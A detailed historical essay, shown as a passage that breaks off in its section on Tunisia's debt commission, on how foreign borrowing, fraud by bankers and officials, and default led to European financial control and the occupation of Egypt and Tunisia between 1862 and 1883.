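# Sovereign debt and financial control in the occupation of Egypt and Tunisia

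## Egypt, Tunisia and European lenders before the loans

In the mid-nineteenth century, Egypt and Tunisia were provinces of the Ottoman Empire that in practice governed themselves. A hereditary khedive ruled Egypt and a hereditary bey ruled Tunisia. From 1862, both countries borrowed heavily in London and Paris, and both defaulted. European commissions then took charge of part of their revenues. France occupied Tunisia in 1881, and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882.

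Many other states defaulted in the same period. In a chapter of *Sovereign Debt Diplomacies* (Pénet and Flores Zendejas, 2021), the economic historian Ali Coşkun Tunçer lists the Ottoman Empire in 1875, Spain in 1877, Argentina in 1890, Portugal in 1892 and Greece in 1893, among others. None of these five became a colony of its creditors, so default alone cannot explain why Egypt and Tunisia were occupied. Part of the explanation is their position before they borrowed anything.

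### Two rulers under one sultan

The Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517 and Tunisia in 1574, and governed neither closely. Around 1881 Tunisia had about 1.5 million people on 45,779 square miles, and Egypt had about 10 million on 400,000. Tunçer takes these figures from a 1913 yearbook, so the population figures are rough.

The bey of Tunis at first had more freedom than the ruler of Egypt. He made his own laws, kept an army and a navy, minted coins, signed treaties and could declare war. He had no embassies abroad, but he dealt directly with the European consuls in Tunis. According to the historian Atabaş, the sultan's government put the arrangement in writing only in 1864, when the grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, confirmed the bey's family in power and left officials, finances and ordinary foreign relations to the bey. In return, the sultan's name had to appear on the bey's coins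 and in the Friday sermon. A firman, or sultan's decree, repeated most of these terms in 1871. It waived any tribute and reserved war and changes of border to the sultan. In Atabaş's account, neither document had a clause on foreign loans, and the bey had already signed a loan with a Paris bank in 1863.

Britain and France disagreed about the bey's status. In May 1881 the British minister Sir Charles Dilke told the House of Commons, according to Hansard, that Britain considered Tunis to be under the sultan's overlordship and that France had held the opposite view since 1838. The disagreement mattered because, if the bey was a sovereign, France could settle Tunisia's future with him alone.

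Muhammad Ali, who ruled Egypt from 1805, defeated the sultan's army, but in 1840 a British force landed at Beirut and drove his troops back to Egypt. The sultan then made the governorship hereditary in Muhammad Ali's family, on strict terms. According to Scott's *The Law Affecting Foreigners in Egypt* (1908), the Egyptian army was to form part of the Ottoman army, and the ruler could not build warships without consent or appoint officers above colonel. His officials also had to collect taxes in the sultan's name. Tunçer infers from the tax rule that the ruler could not borrow abroad without the sultan's permission.

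Ismail, who came to power in 1863, paid to have most of these limits lifted. In 1866 the sultan let him enlarge the army to 30,000 men and pass the throne to his eldest son. In return, Egypt's annual tribute rose from 80,000 purses (about £370,000) to 150,000 purses (£675,000). In 1867 Ismail gained the title of khedive and the right to make agreements with foreign states on customs, police and the post.

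The khedive's freedom to borrow came last. The sultan tightened his control over Egyptian loans in 1869 but gave it up in September 1872. *Mr. Beardsley to Mr. Fish*, a dispatch to Washington from the American consul-general in Egypt, includes a translation of the order, which let the khedive borrow "without asking us for a previous authorization". A firman of June 1873 repeated the permission and removed the limit on the size of the army. The sultan kept his name on the coins, his tribute and a veto over ironclad warships. Beardsley thought the khedive now had "all the material advantages of a sovereign" and few of the burdens.

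Until 1872 a third party could refuse an Egyptian loan, but this power did little to limit borrowing. Said Pasha, Ismail's predecessor, had got round it in 1858 by issuing treasury bonds, which were short-term promises to pay, and in 1860 by borrowing from a French bank in his own name. After 1873 only the caution of lenders limited Egypt's borrowing.

### What France, Britain and Italy wanted

France began its conquest of Algeria in 1830, and Tunisia lay along Algeria's eastern border. Atabaş concludes that French governments wanted a bey who was independent of the sultan and too weak to resist France. François Guizot, who directed French foreign policy in the 1840s, denied any wish to annex Tunisia, but French warships sailed toward the Tunisian coast whenever an Ottoman squadron approached it. Around the end of 1852, the French foreign minister threatened to use force if the sultan sent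 a governor of his own choosing.

Britain's main concern was the route to India. Before the Suez Canal opened in 1869, mail and passengers crossed Egypt by land between the Mediterranean and the Red Sea. By 1845 letters from India could reach London in thirty days, and Scott gives an average of some 15,000 travellers a year for the 1840s. British governments also wanted to keep the Ottoman Empire whole as a check on Russia, and they feared a French naval base in the central Mediterranean. They therefore backed the sultan's claims in Tunisia. Their consul there, Richard Wood, drafted the terms that eventually became the firman of 1871, hoping that France would find it harder to take a territory that the other powers recognised as Ottoman. Much of Atabaş's evidence for French ambitions comes from the dispatches of Wood, who was a rival of the French and had good reason to make those ambitions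 look threatening. But the French threat of force was made directly to the Ottoman ambassador in Paris, so the evidence for it does not depend on Wood.

Italy became a single kingdom only in 1861. Many Italian merchants, farmers and labourers lived in Tunisia, and the Italian government had begun to consider an African colony, though it was not yet a priority. France had a stake in Egypt because a Frenchman, Ferdinand de Lesseps, was building the Suez Canal. No European power could therefore act in either country without regard to the others.

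### Why both rulers outspent their revenue

Nabli (2023), in *The tale of three public debt crises*, links the borrowing of Tunisia, Egypt and the Ottoman government to their attempts to modernise as industrial Europe expanded. This expansion was a real threat to Egypt and Tunisia. A European army had conquered Algeria, and a British force had undone Muhammad Ali's conquests within months. The ruling dynasties of Egypt and Tunisia wanted European-style armies and the schools, offices and tax systems that such armies needed.

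Egypt also spent money on transport. Said completed the railways from Alexandria to Cairo and from Cairo to Suez, and he committed the state to the canal, which led him to issue the treasury bonds of 1858. Ismail also paid for his firmans, and Scott counts this purchase of autonomy among the causes of his debts. According to the official accounts that The Spectator reviewed in April 1876, tribute to the sultan took £685,000 a year, more than a fifth of what Egypt spent on its whole administration. The accounts showed a surplus of £1.8 million, but they allowed nothing for war or military expeditions, so they made Egypt's finances look healthier than they were.

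The Tunisian reforms were partly a response to foreign pressure. After tension between Muslims and Jews in Tunis, the British and French consuls pressed the bey for changes, and in 1857 he promised equal protection for all his subjects, regular taxes and reformed courts. A constitution followed at the start of the 1860s. The treasury paid for all these reforms and fell behind on its bills. Tunisia's domestic floating debt (short-term bills and unpaid accounts) was about half a million pounds in 1861 and doubled in 1862.

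Theft made Tunisia's finances worse. Mahmud Ben Ayed, who ran the state bank and collected several taxes under contract, left for Paris in 1852 and took French nationality. Tunisian officials later estimated that he had embezzled more than 20 million piastres, about a year and a half of the state's budget, and the bey never recovered the money.

### The capitulations

Both governments might have solved some of these problems through taxation, but the capitulations, Ottoman treaty privileges for Europeans, made that much harder. The word comes from the Latin *capitulum*, a heading, because the early grants came in numbered articles, and has nothing to do with surrender. Scott traces the privileges to the crusader kings of Jerusalem, who let Italian merchants live under their own judges and pay only customs duties. Muslim rulers adopted the practice because long-distance trade hardly worked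 without it, and both sides benefited for centuries. The grants originally lapsed when the ruler who made them died, but in the nineteenth century European governments made them permanent by writing them into two-sided treaties.

By then Europeans in Ottoman territory could live and trade freely, took many of their disputes to their own consuls, and paid no tax except customs. Scott adds that Muhammad Ali and his successors in Egypt conceded more than the treaties required, to win European favour.

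A foreign merchant in Alexandria could make a fortune and owe the state only the duty on his goods. The state could not make up the loss by raising import duty, because the treaties also limited it to 8 per cent of the value of the goods. Under the Anglo-Tunisian convention that The London Gazette printed in October 1875, once a British importer had paid his 8 per cent, the bey could put no further internal charge on the goods, whoever bought them. The bey also gave up every state monopoly except tobacco, salt, fisheries and the tanning of hides, and he exempted British subjects from forced loans. Land was an exception to these tax privileges. Under an earlier agreement, The London Gazette's *Convention between the Governments of Great Britain and of Tunis* of 1863, British subjects could own property in Tunisia and paid the same taxes on it as Tunisians did.

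The bey's remaining tax base was mostly the rural population, who paid taxes on land and crops as well as a poll tax. When he needed more money in 1864, he doubled the poll tax, and much of the country rose against him.

Scott, who taught law in Cairo under the British occupation, broadly defended the system and thought that Europeans could not live safely in Egypt without it. But even Adam Block, who represented British and Belgian holders of Ottoman bonds, acknowledged its cost to the treasury. Birdal, in *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt*, quotes his complaint that the trade treaties denied the state "the legitimate means of raising money" for the very reforms that Europeans demanded. As a representative of bondholders, Block had no obvious motive to exaggerate this. In 1931 Anthony Eden told the Commons that Egypt still could not impose direct taxes on British subjects without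 Britain's consent (Hansard, *Egypt taxation british subjects*).

The capitulations also mattered to lenders because they gave an official of a European claimant's own government a part in settling his dispute. Under the 1875 convention, for example, the bey could settle a commercial dispute between a Briton and a Tunisian only "with the concurrence of" the British consul, as The London Gazette shows. In Egypt, mixed courts with European judges later heard such claims, including claims against the government.

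### How a government bond worked

A bond is a tradable promise to repay. Suppose a government sells bonds with a face value of £100 each, which it must repay after twenty years. Investors do not fully trust it, so they pay an issue price of only £80. The coupon, the regular interest payment, is 7 per cent of face value, or £7 a year. The government names a pledged revenue as security, such as the customs receipts of its main port.

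The government receives £80, less the banker's fees, but pays interest on £100. Leaving out the extra £20 that the investor gains when the bond is repaid, the yield is the £7 annual coupon divided by the £80 price, or 8.75 per cent. If a safe British bond yields 3 per cent, the bond spread, the premium that investors want for the risk, is 5.75 percentage points.

If bad news then lowers the market price to £50, the yield rises to 7/50, or 14 per cent. The government still pays £7 a year on each bond it has already sold, but new borrowing becomes more expensive. To raise another £80 at the same coupon, it must promise to repay £160 and to pay £11.20 a year until then. A government that borrows to pay the interest on old loans can quickly fall deep into debt this way.

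The pledge of customs revenue protected lenders less than it appeared to, because the government's own officials still collected the duties. If they spent the money on soldiers, an investor in Paris could do little more than complain.

### What lenders could do about a default

No bankruptcy court existed for states. Bondholders could form a committee and bargain with a state that defaulted, and the London Stock Exchange helped them by keeping the state's new loans off the market until a majority of the old bondholders had accepted a settlement. This put pressure on the state only while it hoped to borrow again.

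Lenders could also turn to their own government. A Commons debate of 1847, recorded in Hansard's *The Spanish Debt*, shows the British position. Lord George Bentinck wanted Britain to act for the holders of unpaid Spanish bonds. He calculated that the revenues of Cuba and Puerto Rico alone would cover the interest, and pointed out that Spain's navy could put up little resistance. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, agreed that Britain had the right to use force but declined to use it. He told the House what he always told lenders who asked beforehand: "If you choose to advance your money, you do it at your own risk".

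Palmerston declined, on grounds of prudence, to make a general promise to collect debts, which would have let private investors draw Britain into disputes without consulting it. Yet in the same speech he said that debtor governments held the interest money in trust for their foreign creditors, that they should pay it before anything else, and that they should raise new taxes if too little remained for public services. Bondholders in the 1860s therefore had a British minister's support for their claim to be paid first, but could not count on the navy to enforce it.

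Tunçer lists the sanctions that creditors and their governments used over the century: seizure of assets by military force, trade restrictions, refusal of new credit and, finally, foreign administrators who collected the debtor's revenues. The use of foreign administrators began with Tunisia. Tunçer argues that the pledges in the bond contracts, together with the capitulations, later served to justify this practice in both Tunisia and Egypt.

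### Chronology, 1862 to 1883

The events below are in chronological order. Most of the dates come from Tunçer in Pénet and Flores Zendejas, but those for the Egyptian decrees of May and November 1876 come from *Modern Egypt* by Lord Cromer, a British official in Egypt.

- **1862:** Egypt takes its first foreign state loan, with the sultan's permission.
- **1863:** Ismail succeeds Said in Egypt. Tunisia takes its first foreign loan.
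- **1864:** A revolt against the doubled poll tax spreads across Tunisia.
- **August 1867:** Tunisia misses a coupon.
- **1868 to 1870:** The bey accepts the Tunisian commission, with French, British and Italian members, and then a debt settlement.
- **1869:** The Suez Canal opens.
- **1870 to 1871:** Prussia and its German allies defeat France.
- **1873:** Egypt takes its largest loan.
- **October and November 1875:** The Ottoman government defaults on part of its debt. Ismail sells his Suez Canal shares to Britain.
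- **April and May 1876:** Egypt suspends payment on its treasury bonds. Ismail creates the Caisse, Egypt's debt commission, and a decree of 7 May merges the country's debts.
- **18 November 1876:** Ismail accepts the Dual Control, under which one British and one French controller supervise revenue and spending.
- **1878:** At the Congress of Berlin Britain lets France know that it will not oppose French control of Tunisia. Ismail appoints a cabinet with two European ministers, and Country Studies describes growing opposition among Egyptian notables and army officers.
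- **1879:** Ismail dismisses the European ministers. The sultan deposes him under British and French pressure, and Tewfik succeeds him.
- **1880:** The Law of Liquidation divides Egypt's revenue between its creditors and its government.
- **April and May 1881:** French troops invade Tunisia. On 12 May the bey signs the Treaty of Bardo, which begins the French protectorate.
- **July to September 1882:** The British fleet bombards Alexandria. A British army defeats the Egyptian army at Tel el-Kebir and occupies Cairo.
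- **1883:** A new bey signs the Convention of La Marsa, which extends French control. Lord Dufferin reports to London on how to reorganise Egypt's government.

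## How the loans worked and why they could not be repaid

Both governments started with short-term debt. Tunisia sold treasury bills to rich Tunisians and resident Europeans, and Egypt issued treasury bonds. When these fell due, a government that had no spare revenue to repay them pledged a tax as security and had a banker in Paris or London sell long-term bonds. The banker kept a share of the proceeds.

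The new money paid off the old bills, but the government had given up part of its income to get it. The government then fell behind on salaries and suppliers, issued new bills, and within a few years needed another bond issue, partly to pay the interest on the first one. *Modern History of the Arab Countries*, by the Soviet historian Lutsky (1969), describes this cycle in Egypt. Said left more than £6 million of treasury bonds when he died in 1863, and most of the 1864 loan went to paying them off. By the mid-1870s Egypt's floating debt had reached £26 million, some of it at 25 per cent interest a year.

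### Tunisia's loan of 1863

Early in 1863 the bey let it be known that he wanted to borrow 25 million francs (£1 million) abroad. The British consul backed the London bankers, and the French consul backed the Paris bankers. The bey turned down an offer from the Rothschilds of 25 million francs at 8 per cent and chose Émile Erlanger, a Frankfurt banker based in Paris.

Toussaint (2016), in *Francia se apoderó de Túnez usando la deuda como arma*, calls the loan a swindle. He is not a neutral source, since he argues that Tunisia should have repudiated its debts of the 1860s. But he takes much of his evidence from Victor Villet, a French treasury inspector who investigated the loan in 1872 and 1873. The French government had authorised the loan, so Villet had no obvious reason to discredit it.

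The commonly quoted terms are a face value of 35 million francs, a coupon of 7 per cent, an issue price of 96 and a life of fifteen years, with the poll tax as security. Tunisia received about 30 million francs and promised to pay back about 65 million. Spread evenly over fifteen years, 65 million is 4.33 million a year. The true cost of the loan is the interest rate r at which those fifteen payments are worth 30 million francs at the start:

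4.33 × (1 − 1/(1 + r)¹⁵) ÷ r = 30

If r is 0.117, then (1 + r)¹⁵ is 5.26 and the payments are worth 4.33 × 6.92, or 30.0 million. Tunisia therefore paid about 11.7 per cent a year. The bey had gone to Paris for a lower rate, but this was barely less than the 12 per cent or so that lenders in Tunis were charging.

Toussaint's figures confirm the sum received. Erlanger reported issuing 78,692 bonds of 500 francs each at a price of 480 francs, which would have brought in 37.8 million francs. He kept 65 francs per bond, or 5.1 million. Villet found that another 2.7 million had gone missing, and Toussaint thinks Erlanger and the bey's prime minister, Mustapha Khaznadar, probably took it. Subtracting both amounts leaves 30.0 million francs.

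The face value is more doubtful, because 78,692 bonds of 500 francs make 39.3 million francs, not 35 million. The higher figure also fits Toussaint's repayment total of 65.1 million better. At 7 per cent, fifteen equal payments add up to 64.8 million on a loan of 39.3 million, but only 57.6 million on 35 million. Toussaint also describes each bond as if the whole 500 francs fell due at the end. Tunisia would then have owed almost 81 million, so his total makes sense only if the bey repaid the principal gradually. The 11.7 per cent is unaffected, because it depends only on what Tunisia received and what it had to pay.

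An investor who bought at the issue price earned a little under 8 per cent on the same payments. Tunisia paid a higher rate than this because the bey never received 7.8 million francs that investors were supposed to have paid.

It is not even certain how many of the bonds investors bought. Erlanger said he had sold about 38,000 in Paris and 40,000 in Tunis. A Paris financial paper estimated in 1869 that he had failed to sell about 30,000 and had pawned them to a bank, the Comptoir d'escompte, to raise the cash he owed the bey. Erlanger later reported buying back almost 29,000 bonds on the market. Toussaint points out that such large purchases should have raised the price but did not, and infers that Erlanger had held those bonds all along. If so, he charged commission on bonds he never sold and also collected the interest on them.

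The loan was meant to pay off the bey's treasury bills. According to Villet, holders of old bills collected their money at the office of Erlanger's agent in Tunis, and a broker working for the government nearby took the money back in exchange for new bills, which he sold at 91 per cent of face value. Villet called this a "comedy" of repayment and reckoned that it increased the debt by about 15 million. He also found that the loan money delivered to the bey's palace had gone into a special account and never entered the state's general accounts. Within a year the money was gone, and Tunisia had a large foreign debt and a bigger domestic debt than before.

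### The revolt of 1864

The new debt cost more than the pledged tax could bring in. At the old rate of 36 piastres a man, the poll tax took about 45 days' wages from most peasants. In September 1863 the government decided to double it to 72 piastres and extend it to five large towns that had been exempt. Hayreddin Pasha, a former minister, objected that collecting the extra tax would require an army, and that paying for the army would use up most of the proceeds.

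The tribes of the interior refused to pay. In March 1864 the French vice-consul at Sfax reported that they had agreed to unite as soon as a force left Tunis to collect the tax. In April rebels killed General Farhat, a provincial governor who had opposed the tax. Ali ben Ghedhahem, a former secretary to a governor, led the revolt in the west, and his followers called him "the people's bey". The coastal cities of Sfax and Sousse rose soon afterwards. Toussaint writes that the rebels accused Khaznadar of selling the country to the French and pointed to Erlanger's loan as proof.

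On 21 April the bey cancelled the increase and suspended the constitution. France, Britain, Italy and the sultan sent warships, each partly to keep watch on the others. The sultan's envoy brought half a million francs in gold, and the bey raised more by selling the next olive harvest to European merchants in advance. With this money he hired troops and put down the revolt.

His generals then took from the rebel districts far more than the cancelled tax would have cost them. A French vice-consul estimated that the government raised 23 million piastres from the Sahel, the eastern coastal region, between October 1864 and January 1865, and that its agents extorted another 5 million for themselves. French officials described collectors torturing people, including the old, to make them pay. According to Toussaint, the campaign brought in about 30 million piastres altogether, well above a normal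 year's revenue, and most of it quickly went on debt payments and new purchases. The government could not repeat the campaign, because the people of the Sahel had handed over their savings and property as well as their income.

### The second loan and Tunisia's default

In March 1865 the bey borrowed from Erlanger again. Accounts of the loan's face value range from 25.9 million francs to Toussaint's figure of 36.8 million. Investors now paid only 380 francs for a 500-franc bond. On Toussaint's figures, Tunisia received less than 20 million francs and had to repay 75.4 million over fifteen years, this time with the principal due at the end, which is an effective interest rate of about 15 per cent a year.

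Erlanger also profited from how the government spent the money. He contracted to supply a hundred modern rifled cannon for a million francs. Villet found that Erlanger had delivered old guns that had cost him about 200,000 francs, with a kind of cap fitted over the breech. Erlanger and his partners also persuaded the bey to buy two useless ships at the price of new ones.

Khaznadar had little reason to stop any of this. The *Memorandum for the President of the French Republic*, submitted by Tunisia's truth commission (IVD), describes him as corrupt and says he took a commission on every public transaction. Other Tunisians also gained. Caligiuri, Conte and Sabatini (2024) argue in *Debt Economy and Class Transformation in Tunisia* that foreign borrowing helped create a local capitalist class that drew its power from business with foreign financiers. Officials and rich merchants held treasury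 bills, so they earned interest on the debt that the poll tax was meant to pay.

By 1867 the total debt was £6.7 million. Interest and repayments came to about £1 million a year, which was more than the government's entire tax revenue. The bey needed another loan, but investors in Paris had just lost money in Mexico, where a new government had repudiated bonds that Erlanger had sold. In February 1867 Erlanger offered 200,000 new Tunisian bonds and sold only 11,033. Other bankers asked for about 15 per cent.

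The harvest also failed that year. The bey kept exporting food to earn cash, and Toussaint cites estimates of 20,000 deaths from famine and cholera. In August 1867 Tunisia missed an interest payment on its bonds, and their price collapsed in Paris.

### Egypt's loans, 1862 to 1873

Egypt borrowed far more. Hermann Oppenheim, a Prussian-born banker with houses in Paris and Alexandria, arranged most of the big loans. The firm of Frühling and Goschen was his London agent for the early ones.

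The amounts that Egypt received became a political issue in Britain. In June 1884, Hansard records, the Irish MP T. P. O'Connor told the Commons that the bankers should refund their excess commissions. George Goschen, an MP and former partner in Frühling and Goschen, answered him, and another MP, J. C. M'Coan, who knew Egypt well, corrected them both. The figures below for 1862, 1864, 1866, 1868 and 1873 come from this debate, and those for 1865, 1867 and 1870 from Lutsky.

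| Year | Lender or agent | Face value (£m) | Received (£m) | Share received | Security pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1862 | Oppenheim, through Frühling and Goschen | 3.29 | 2.50 | 76% | Revenue of Delta provinces |
| 1864 | Oppenheim, through Frühling and Goschen | 5.70 | 4.86 | 85% | Revenue of three Delta provinces |
| 1865 | Anglo-Egyptian Bank | 3.39 | 2.75 | 81% | Khedive's estates |
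| 1866 | Frühling and Goschen | 3.00 | 2.64 | 88% | State railways |
| 1867 | Imperial Ottoman Bank | 2.08 | 1.70 | 82% | Khedive's estates |
| 1868 | Oppenheim and partner banks | 11.89 | 7.19 | 60% | State revenue |
| 1870 | Bischoffsheim and Goldschmidt | 7.14 | 5.00 | 70% | Khedive's estates |
| 1873 | Oppenheim and partner banks | 32.00 | 20.74, partly in treasury bonds | 65% | Railways of Lower Egypt, personal and indirect taxes, salt tax and others |
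| **Total** | | **68.5** | **47.4** | **69%** | |

M'Coan counted nine loans up to 1879, with a total face value of £77 million. The eight loans in the table and a Rothschild loan of £8.5 million in 1879 add up to exactly that amount, so the face values are reliable. The sums Egypt received are less certain. According to a question printed in Hansard in August 1882, Stephen Cave, a British MP who examined Egypt's accounts in the winter of 1875–76, could get "no particulars of the amount really received" on the 1862 loan.

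The terms got worse as the loans got bigger. In the 1868 loan contract, Egypt promised not to issue another loan for five years. Ismail avoided this restriction in 1870 by borrowing against his own estates, and in 1872 he took out another loan, not shown in the table, through the Franco-Egyptian Bank. After the 1873 loan, he had pledged almost all of the state's general revenue.

Cave calculated that none of the loans cost Egypt less than 12 per cent a year and that the railway loan of 1866 cost 26.9 per cent. An old Encyclopaedia Britannica article, reproduced by The Victorian Web, explains that these percentages include the sinking fund, the money set aside each year to repay the principal. Later critics often repeated the percentages as if they were interest rates. Egypt paid off the railway loan in six yearly instalments of £500,000, the last in January 1874. If it paid 7 per cent on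 the balance still owing, the interest cost on the £2.64 million it received was about 10 per cent. The railway loan strained the treasury mainly because Egypt had to repay it so quickly.

### What Egypt received in 1873

Ismail took the £32 million loan of 1873 to clear his floating debt. In the Commons debate, O'Connor put the proceeds at £20,740,077, including £9 million in Egypt's own treasury bonds. That leaves about £11.7 million in cash, a little over a third of the face value, so Lutsky is wrong to write that Egypt received £20 million in cash.

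According to M'Coan, the bankers bought the bonds on the market at 65 per cent of face value and handed them to the Egyptian treasury at 93. He put the net proceeds at £17.81 million, almost £3 million less than O'Connor did. The two figures agree fairly well if M'Coan counted the bonds at the price the bankers had paid. At 65 per cent, £9 million of bonds are worth £5.85 million, which with the £11.7 million in cash makes about £17.6 million.

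Which figure is better depends on what the bonds were worth to Egypt. They had value to the treasury because taking them back cancelled debts that it would otherwise have had to pay in full. But Egypt could have bought some of them itself at the low market price. The bankers kept the difference between 65 and 93, which came to about £2.5 million on £9 million of bonds.

The £32 million loan carried 7 per cent interest and a 1 per cent sinking fund, which together came to £2.56 million a year. That was 12 per cent of the proceeds by O'Connor's figure and 14 per cent by M'Coan's. Lutsky gives the yearly charge as £3.5 million, which is too high for these terms. The loan was meant to clear the floating debt, but the £11.7 million in cash and £9 million in cancelled bonds it provided were not enough.

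### The muqabala

Ismail also raised money at home. Under the muqabala law of 1871, a landowner could permanently halve his land tax by paying six years' tax in advance, on top of his ordinary tax. Someone who owed £10 a year could pay an extra £60 and then owe £5 a year. Saving £5 a year on a payment of £60 was an annual return of 8.3 per cent, as long as the government kept its word. Few landowners could find so much money at once, so the government let them pay in twelve yearly instalments.

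The muqabala was in effect a loan from Egypt's landowners. The Britannica article estimated that the government would collect about £27 million in all and give up about £2.5 million a year from 1885, an annual cost of 9.3 per cent. Foreign loans cost more, but the article compared the muqabala to suicide. Land tax brought in nearly half of Egypt's revenue, and the government was permanently selling a large part of that tax to pay debts that fell due within months.

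Ismail himself seems to have lost track of the tax relief he had sold. The Spectator reported in 1876 that when he gave Cave a forecast of his revenue after 1886, he overstated it by £2.5 million a year, the same amount as the relief, and then corrected himself. Cave had to rely on figures from Egyptian officials, who would not let a European into the treasury.

Lutsky estimates that the muqabala raised £15.7 million between 1873 and 1878, while O'Connor puts the total at £17 million by 1879. In 1874 the government sought another £5 million through a second domestic loan and made subscription compulsory, but Lutsky says it collected less than £2 million. Landowners who had paid the muqabala did not get the permanent relief they had been promised, because the government abolished the scheme in 1880.

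### The Ottoman default and the Suez shares

A banking crisis in Vienna, Berlin and New York in 1873 made London lenders cautious. Drawing on British archives, Bay (2024) shows in *İngiliz Belgelerine Göre Stephen Cave’in Mısır Özel Misyonu* that French bankers kept lending to Ismail, but for short periods and at very high rates. By the autumn of 1875, Egypt had about £22 million of floating debt due in 1876. Its revenue was about £10.5 million a year, and according to Lutsky, debt payments already took about 80 per cent of it.

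After the Ottoman government partially defaulted in October 1875, investors expected Egypt, an Ottoman province, to default too. Its bond prices fell sharply, and Ismail could no longer issue new bonds. A letter from the period, published in translation by Boston College, reports that Ismail was convinced Egypt could not bear the interest on its floating debt and would make any sacrifice to get rid of it. The letter adds that Turkey's troubles had made the matter urgent.

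Ismail could still raise money quickly by selling Egypt's 176,602 shares in the Suez Canal Company, about 45 per cent of the total. He looked for a buyer in France and Britain. While the French hesitated, the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, borrowed the money from the Rothschilds and bought the shares in November 1875 for about £4 million. Lutsky stresses how bad the deal was for Egypt, which had spent £16 million on the canal and sold shares that were worth £35 million by 1910. But the government had bills due in a few weeks and could not wait for the shares to rise. The £4 million covered about half a year's debt payments. The sale also made the British government the largest single shareholder in the canal, although private French investors together held more shares and the company was still run from Paris.

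Ismail had also asked Britain for two officials to help reorganise his finances, because he thought a modern treasury would reassure lenders. Britain instead sent Cave to examine all his accounts. Ismail resisted, fearing that other governments would demand the same access. Britain published Cave's report on 3 April 1876, and on 8 April Ismail suspended payment on his treasury bonds. Bay argues that the British government deliberately turned a slow bankruptcy into a sudden one. Publication probably did hasten the default. But £22 million was due that year, more than twice Egypt's revenue, so Ismail would have defaulted anyway unless lenders had renewed almost all of it.

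Cave's report put the total debt at that point at £75 million, while the khedive's decree of May 1876 put it at £91 million. According to Hansard, Cave told the Commons that he had left out £5 million of loans that were nearly paid off. Another £5 million of the gap came from the higher cost of converting the debt under the new scheme, mostly a bonus to holders of treasury bonds. The settlement itself therefore added to the debt that Egypt had to service after its default.

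### Why the debts were too large

Falling cotton prices are the weakest of the usual explanations for the defaults. During the American Civil War, European mills could not get cotton from the southern states, and Egyptian growers sold theirs at several times the old price. When the war ended in 1865, the price fell and Egyptian peasants had less money to pay taxes. But Ismail took his two largest loans, totalling £44 million, in 1868 and 1873, when he knew the boom was over. Tunisia, which defaulted before Egypt, depended on olives and grain rather than cotton.

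Bay puts most of the blame on Ismail, who spent heavily on bribes and gifts in Istanbul and wanted an African empire. Lutsky instead uses Cave's figures to argue that the canal, the bankers' deductions and interest account for nearly all of the debt. Between 1864 and 1875, Egypt's revenue was £94 million and its spending was £97 million, a shortfall of only £3 million in twelve years. That spending included public works, the court, payments to the sultan and wars in Sudan and Ethiopia.

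His conclusion depends on which spending he assigns to taxes and which to loans. He assigns tax revenue to the palaces and wars, which leaves the loans to cover the canal and the interest. One could just as well assign the taxes to the interest and say that Ismail borrowed to pay for the wars. The Britannica article defends Ismail in a similar way, and the same objection applies. It subtracts £30 million of interest and other payments and £10 million of compensation to the canal company from the £45 million Ismail received, and concludes that he could have squandered only about £4 million. The figures do show that luxury alone could not have produced a debt of this size, because without the canal and the cost of borrowing, Ismail's taxes would nearly have covered his spending, including the palaces.

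The case against the bankers is strongest in Tunisia, where Villet documented fraud. But the fraud needed Khaznadar's help, so the explanation there includes both a dishonest government and dishonest lenders.

In Egypt the bankers had a better defence. O'Connor accused Frühling and Goschen of keeping about £900,000 on their loans, and another member put the figure at £799,000. Goschen denied that his firm had received anything close to either sum. He said it had only acted as London agent for contractors who had already settled the terms. He also argued that a low issue price was normal for a risky borrower. In 1865 Austria had to promise to repay £14.8 million to get £10 million, while Egypt promised £12 million for £10 million on his firm's loans. M'Coan, who was generally critical of the lenders, agreed that the firm had behaved the most honestly of those involved, and added that 12 per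 cent was the ordinary rate of interest in Egypt.

Goschen's defence does not cover the later loans, which his firm did not handle. In 1873 Egypt promised to repay about £15.4 million for every £10 million it received, or £18 million on M'Coan's figure. The loans of 1868 and 1873 account for about three-quarters of the £21 million gap between face value and receipts in the table. Some of that gap was fair payment for risk, since the investors later suffered a default. But the bankers' profit on the treasury bonds in 1873 had nothing to do with risk to investors. They could make it because Ismail urgently needed cash and had few other ways to raise it.

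A more favourable view is that Egypt borrowed for sound investments that needed more time to become profitable. Cave leaned towards this view and, according to Country Studies, judged that Egypt's resources made it solvent and that it needed time and proper servicing of its debts. Much of what Ismail built was useful, but he paid too much for it. Lutsky says that contractors charged more than £2.5 million for harbour works at Alexandria that had cost £1.5 million. Other investments were poor from the start. Ismail used the loans of 1865 and 1867 to buy sugar estates and build refineries, and his own minister Nubar Pasha told Cave that foreign sugar was cheaper in Egypt even after the 8 per cent import duty.

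On Lutsky's figures, revenue rose from £2 million in 1861 to £10.5 million in 1875, or more than 12 per cent a year, which is about what the loans cost. If that growth had continued, Egypt might have kept up with its creditors. But much of it came from raising the land tax from 40 to 160 piastres per feddan (about an acre), an increase Ismail could hardly repeat. Part of the rest was muqabala money, an advance on future taxes, and Cave expected revenue to fall to about £8.5 million once the tax relief promised in return began. More time would have helped Egypt only if its creditors had also accepted lower interest.

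## Tunisia's debt commission, 1867 to 1878

Tunisia's creditors eventually accepted lower interest in return for control of about half of the country's revenue. The bargaining began in August 1867, when the bey missed an interest payment on his Paris bonds, and lasted until March 1870. It took so long because two groups of creditors had claims on the same taxes, and each had the support of European governments.

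### Two groups of creditors

The first group had bought the bonds that Erlanger sold in Paris in 1863 and 1865, for which the bey had pledged the poll tax and the customs revenue. The second group had lent to the government inside Tunisia or supplied it with goods on credit. *Debt and Imperialism in Pre-Protectorate Tunisia, 1867-1870* (Sabatini and Conte, 2018) describes these local creditors as mainly Italian and British protégés, meaning people under those countries' protection.

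The fullest account of their dispute is by d'Estournelles de Constant, in *La Conquête de la Tunisie*, first published in 1891. He was a French diplomat who helped set up the protectorate, and he tends to blame French setbacks on British and Italian intrigue. But he takes many of his figures from the commission's reports.

In March 1867 Khaznadar, the prime minister, offered to replace the local creditors' assorted bills with uniform bonds paying 12 per cent. He did this in four rounds, called "conversions", the last in January 1868. As security he pledged the poll tax and the customs, although the Paris bondholders already had a claim on both. The local creditors formed their own committee and collected the taxes themselves rather than rely on the government to hand over the money.

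Khaznadar also used the conversions to raise cash. He issued more bonds than the local creditors wanted, and in the last round he sold them, mostly in England, for 18 francs or less per 100 francs of face value. He issued about 40 million francs of conversion bonds in all, but the floating debt kept growing.

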